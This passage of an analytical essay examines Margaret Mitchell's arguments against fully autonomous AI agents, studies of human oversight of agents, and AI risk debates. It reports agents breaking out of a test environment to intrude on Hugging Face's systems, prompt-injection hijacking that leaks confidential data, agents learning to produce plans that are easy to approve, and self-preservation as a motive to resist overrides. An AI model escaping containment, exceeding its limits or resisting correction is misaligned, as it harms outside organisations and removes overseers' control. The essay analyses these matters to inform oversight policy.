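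The paper's four named authors published a joint statement the same day, 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. (DAIR is Gebru's research institute.)

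Max Tegmark, president of FLI and coauthor of the study of maps inside language models, told Reuters that short-term and long-term risks both deserve attention. He said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, and that citing a paper implies only that its authors support the sentence that cites it. This defence seems weak, because the cited authors say the sentence misuses their work.

A much shorter statement followed two months later. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

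The critics' best argument rests on those last signatures. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound impressive, and an executive who worries publicly about the distant future may get fewer questions about the present. Bender made another version of this argument in 2023, when she told BuzzFeed News that companies must not "displace that accountability to the so-called AI systems themselves".

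Later warnings don't fit this explanation well. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports both statements and the new demands in Washington that followed. It is hard to see what either company gained from this. A sincere warning can still make a product look impressive, so the critics could be right about some of the effects even where they are wrong about motives, but whether a warning is true doesn't depend on who profits from it.

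Futrelle bases this argument on disclosures in the summer of 2026, when several companies reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, beginning with an intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Futrelle compares such reports to seeing a cockroach, which usually means there are more, and concludes that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. The critics' answer from 2023 still applies, since a company chose to build those agents and to run them with too few restraints. That answer explains well who is responsible, but it doesn't make the agents any easier to control. Both sides call for more regulation.

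The complaint about distraction can at least be tested. If it were right, money, laws and news coverage devoted to present harms should have shrunk as talk of extinction grew, or grown more slowly than they otherwise would have, though slower growth is hard to measure. The pause letter seems to have had the opposite effect on a small scale, since reporters who probably would not have covered a two-year-old paper about language models were soon quoting its authors.

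### What Mitchell asked of the Senate

On 1 November 2023 Mitchell gave a statement on "High Impact AI" to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. She organised it around groups of people: those who create data or appear in it, those who develop, deploy or use AI, and those it is used on, with or without their agreement. She discussed how regulation might apply for each group.

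Her 2024 testimony collects the policy ideas from that forum and other events in Congress. She wanted Congress to

- pay for research on how training data affects a model's behaviour, and for the federal standards institute, NIST;
- require companies to document foreseeable harms before they deploy a system;
- make platforms label AI-generated media;
- strengthen protection for whistleblowers, which she called "virtually meaningless" at present, since companies can easily disguise retaliation;
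- give people harmed by AI a way to seek redress.

She suggested that the law should specify what companies must show, such as equal performance across protected groups, and let them decide how. To protect trade secrets, they could show some of the evidence to auditors in confidence. Her proposal would add legal force and outside checks to the model card.

The testimony also suggests that Mitchell does not deny existential risk, despite her reputation as an opponent of talk about it. She accepted that a model could cause "world-wide existential harm", for example by activating weapons while generating false explanations, and wrote of present and long-term dangers that "the solutions are largely the same". If so, attention to one should help with the other, which weakens the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

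Her argument that the solutions are the same is weaker. She argued that a model is most likely to do either kind of harm when its training data contains something similar, so developers should measure and curate the data. This approach works well for images of children or instructions for hacking. But developers now also train agents by rewarding them for success, and agents trained this way can learn tactics that no document describes.

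### Criticism from the other side

Most objections to Mitchell's views come from people who think she underrates AI, but some of her old allies reject the idea of using it responsibly. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call it an "untenable middle ground" to acknowledge the harms of these systems while holding space for ethical use. They are criticizing a general attitude, not Mitchell, but her proposals to the Senate and her job as chief ethics scientist at a company that distributes models make sense only if such a middle ground is tenable.

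Bender and Muldowney think people on the middle ground tend to hear criticism of a product as criticism of themselves, or answer it by pointing out that the critic eats meat and takes flights. They advise people to ask what each tool does instead of defending "AI" as a whole, since the usefulness of software that turns scanned pages into text, for instance, is no argument for chatbots. Mitchell would presumably agree, as the AGI paper also argues for being specific. The disagreement is over products such as chatbots. For Bender and Muldowney, defending even careful use of them means "carrying water for these clearly bad actors".

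They also dismiss scientific results as a defence of AI, because media coverage often obscures which technology produced them. That suspicion was reasonable for a long time and still is for many press releases, but it has little force against a theorem whose proof anyone can check in Lean.

Their question for careful users is harder to answer. Someone who says "I verify every output" may be losing the skill that verification requires, and would have trouble noticing. Mitchell and her coauthors raise almost the same worry in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, but treat it as a reason to change how people build and use agents.

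## From 2025: The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell's proposals for agents start from a limit on their autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints people have set. All four authors worked at Hugging Face. The paper came out in February 2025, when companies had just begun to market agents as the next major technology.

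### What an agent is, and five levels of control

The paper defines agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A plan is context-specific if the software makes it for the situation at hand, such as working out how to get a refund from a particular hotel. A program that forwards every invoice to the accountant makes no such plan. An environment is non-deterministic if the same action can have different results, as when one email gets an answer and another doesn't.

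Mitchell and colleagues then rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. The table applies their five levels to managing email.

| Level | What the model decides | Managing email | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises new messages | Everything that happens to the mail |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | It judges whether a message is urgent, and the program alerts the user or files it | What each path does |
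| Tool call | How to run a function, including its inputs | It calls the "reply" function and supplies the recipient and the text | Which functions the program offers, and when it stops |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order and for how long | It reads a thread, checks the calendar, writes to three people, waits for answers and books a room | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and what new code to write | It finds no function for moving old mail to another service, so it writes a program that does this and runs it | Nothing |

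With a router, the user no longer chooses which messages to see first, and a wrong guess can hide an important one. With tool calls, a model may send messages under the user's name. A multi-step agent may arrange a meeting with three people before the user knows about it. At each of these levels, a developer can prevent the agent from deleting mail by leaving out the delete function, but this no longer works once the agent writes its own code.

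Much of the control in the right-hand column belongs to the developer. The user of an email assistant, for example, didn't write its functions and may not know what they are. The paper often refers to control that "a user cedes", which obscures the developer's share.

The last level is also ambiguous. The paper's table counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, but in the text the code must also go beyond predefined constraints. Ordinary coding agents write and run code, often inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) or with a person approving commands, so they fit the table's definition but mostly not the text's. The authors probably meant the definition in the text, since they favour "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control. If so, they object to the missing limits, and writing code matters mainly because it makes limits hard to keep.

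### Benefits and risks by value

Mitchell and colleagues compared the levels by collecting statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorting the benefits and harms under fourteen values. They judge that autonomy mainly adds risk for nine of these values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. They expect both gains and losses for the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability).

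Accuracy illustrates the reasoning. When a simple processor makes a mistake, the user gets a bad summary and may notice, but a multi-step agent builds its next step on the same mistake. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and no step repairs an earlier one, a fifty-step task comes out right about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Real agents catch some of their own errors, so their accuracy declines more slowly than this as steps are added.

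The paper's safety concern is that individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm. In one of its examples, an outsider hijacks an agent, makes it send out confidential information, and uses that information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to choose further targets. An email agent is especially vulnerable to hijacking because anyone who knows the address can send it text.

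The paper's best argument for treating the last level differently is about security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can, for instance, block communication with third parties. At the last level, an agent can write new code, which might open a route that no developer thought to block.

The paper also mentions real benefits, such as help for a blind person on a busy staircase, robots that defuse bombs, and a meeting assistant that shows how long each person has spoken, though the last of these needs hardly any autonomy.

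The authors sort the risks carefully, but they didn't count accidents at each level of autonomy, so their claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on their judgement about each value. Some of those judgements have little support. For example, they mark humanlikeness as a growing risk while saying that even a simple processor can be uncannily humanlike, and they don't explain why giving the system more control over the program would make this worse.

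### From rising risk to "should not be developed"

Even if risk does rise at every level, that doesn't tell anyone where to stop. Write B(n) for the benefit of level n and R(n) for its risk. To prefer level 4 to level 5, one needs

R(5) − R(4) > B(5) − B(4),

which is a stronger claim than R(5) > R(4). It says that the last step adds more risk than benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that full autonomy adds a lot of risk, since code written without constraints could override the guardrails that kept the lower levels of autonomy safe. They mostly assume that it adds little benefit. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, yet they also write that usefulness, efficiency and relevance grow as agents gain control, and that autonomous systems might find new answers to environmental problems. They would presumably reply that a semi-autonomous agent can deliver nearly all of this. That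 seems right for email, since few people need an assistant that invents its own tools. It is less obvious for a spacecraft out of radio contact, or for defending a network against an attack that is over in seconds.

The paper considers the arguments that full autonomy would help scientists understand human intelligence and that artificial general intelligence would require it. It responds that people should keep some control over such a system if anyone builds one. This restates the paper's position more than it defends it. The recommendations are milder than the title, calling for clear levels of autonomy, reliable ways to override an agent, and better methods of checking that it stays within its limits.

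Another premise is that a person with formal control can use it. The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. They had an independent source of information and enough time to consult it, but someone who must approve an agent's next command often lacks both.

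### Other places to draw the line

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role: an operator who runs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who signs off, or an observer. They illustrate the levels with one agent that has the same model, tools and environment at each level and differs only in how it involves the user. When the agent is asked to research the economic effects of generative AI, it suggests search terms to an operator. It drafts a plan that a collaborator can edit directly, whereas a consultant can only comment and wait for a new draft.

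Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, and that a very capable agent can still check with its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised, so it can have high autonomy but low agency. They cite Mitchell's paper as an example of work that uses the two words interchangeably.

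An email agent that writes new code but shows every program to the user before running it is at or near the top of Mitchell's scale, yet its user is still an approver. A crude filter that deletes suspected junk without telling the user is near the bottom, and its user is only an observer. The filter is not necessarily safer, since it could delete a job offer. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, which would at least make someone responsible for checking.

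*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) has a title similar to that of Mitchell's paper but defines full autonomy differently. It uses a three-level scale from 1990, on which a system pursues objectives it was given at the first level, adapts to changes in its environment at the second, and develops its own objectives at the third. Full autonomy is the third level without "responsible human oversight". By this definition, an agent that empties an inbox because its user told it to is not fully autonomous, however much code it writes to do so.

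Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments, ranging from existential threat to inherited bias, and they reject letting the rule lapse after some years because several of the arguments would still apply. But they say that autonomous weapons at the second level, without oversight, would be enough to threaten humanity. If so, a system can be that dangerous without having its own objectives, and their main concern is the lack of oversight.

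### Can people supervise agents?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes. Each study had twelve participants and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the opening study, employees of a large technology company ran three agent tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding runs that had technical problems or timed out, the person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, including ten of twelve on the aquarium task. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so this failure rate isn't typical. The study is more useful for showing how people missed the errors. In the one failed pizza order, the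 agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable.

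For the last study, the team built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People took less time to find errors (−0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18), though twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85), which is a problem for oversight.

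The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to agents in their 2026 paper on oversight. Users have their own task to finish and must also follow plans, commands and messages that arrive faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, people stop looking at what they approve.

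For example, if an agent asks for approval 1,000 times a week and two of the requests are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and gets a lot more done than a colleague who reads every request.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that the damage can feed back into the agent. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, the system learns to produce plans that are easy to approve. This is plausible, though Mitchell and her coauthors present it as a possibility.

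Their evidence that skills decay is mixed. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent. They also cite programmers' complaints that the work has become stultifying, but boredom isn't the same as lost ability. They answer the suggestion that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by saying that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn.

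This is a problem for the 2025 paper, which shares two authors with the 2026 one. If approval is often a formality, a semi-autonomous agent with a tired supervisor may be little safer than one with no supervisor, and the supervisor's approval makes it look safer than it is.

The newer paper's remedies are meant to save human attention for when it is most needed. Developers can limit what an agent may do without permission and group related actions for a single review. Employers can schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and bar anyone who gains from an output from approving it. They can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use it to review performance.

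Bainbridge's objection therefore damages any scheme in which safety depends on a person watching closely for hours, but it does little harm to a limit that someone sets in advance with a clear head and that software then enforces. An agent with no delete function can't delete anything, even while the user is asleep. An agent that can write its own delete function removes this protection, which needed no vigilance, and that is a better reason for Mitchell's line below the last level than most of those in the 2025 paper.

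### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Agents have been a fairly small subject on @mmitchell_ai, but the 2025 paper came up there again in October 2026. By then there was a case to test it against, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July.

One could easily read this as support for the paper. Agents that could write and run code exceeded limits people had set, and they harmed an organisation that had not ceded control to anyone. The paper mostly discusses risks to people who choose to use an agent, so in this respect the event was worse than the paper's framing suggests.

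Others would say that OpenAI restricted its agents badly. In the Substack post *Is AI Sentient?*, mvaleadvocate writes that the company was running an internal test of hacking ability in an environment without open internet access. They would argue that an agent assigned to break into things is not typical and that an environment it can leave is faulty, so OpenAI needs better containment and doesn't have to give up a whole class of software.

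But better containment may not be enough, because restrictions that held one year's agents may not hold the next year's. By the paper's text, agents in a closed environment are semi-autonomous because somebody has constrained them, but the constraints on these agents didn't hold. The event therefore supports the claim that fully autonomous agents can override human limits. It also shows that a developer may not know whether its system is semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. A single break-in can't show that risk rises with each level of autonomy, and nothing about this one suggests that requiring a person to click "approve" would have prevented it. The paper's recommendation to verify that agents stay within their limits looks the most relevant.

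Mitchell's own remarks fit both readings. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she in effect called for better restrictions, saying that agents most need innovation in guardrails, security and privacy, and that developers were not seriously dealing with the lack of it.

Her employer, Hugging Face, has interests on more than one side of the argument. As the target, it has reason to stress OpenAI's carelessness. It also distributes smolagents, a software library for building agents that act by writing code, so it has reason to hope that such agents are acceptable with proper limits.

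### Self-preservation and AI welfare

During a test, an agent broke into another company's systems. The Substack post treats this as part of a pattern that points to sentience. But persistence is weak evidence of sentience, since an agent trained by reward may keep trying whether or not it feels anything.

Popular stories about scheming machines are often even weaker. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4 got a human worker to help it pass a test that keeps bots off websites. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports, based on the transcripts, that researchers had told the model to hire a person and had supplied the account, a false name and a credit card.

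Mitchell has warned against teaching models that they need self-preservation. The warning fits the demand for reliable overrides in the 2025 paper, because an agent that treats its own survival as a goal has a reason to resist them. The paper reprints Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The third law requires a robot to protect its own existence, but only when doing so does not conflict with human safety or human orders.

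Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, goes further in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He says flatly that AI systems are not conscious, and objects to the constitution Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. Anthropic says there that it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count. Suleyman thinks this in effect trains Claude to expect rights, and that such a system may be impossible to control. The danger is worth taking seriously, but telling a model that its status is uncertain is different from telling it to protect itself. And if Anthropic really is uncertain, training Claude to deny any moral status would train it to assert something Anthropic doesn't know to be true.

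Cameron Berg disagrees with Suleyman about consciousness. In *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025), he argues that growing evidence has made it untenable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced models are conscious. Even if he is right, Mitchell could still be right about training, since a conscious system that fought its operators would be no less dangerous. His view would be a bigger problem for how the 2025 paper weighs benefits against risks. Mitchell and colleagues write that AI agents are not known to have mental states, and they conclude that no value in agency itself offsets the risks of granting more of it. All fourteen of their values concern agents' effects on people. If an agent had interests of its own, restricting it might still be justified, but the paper doesn't account for the harm to the agent.
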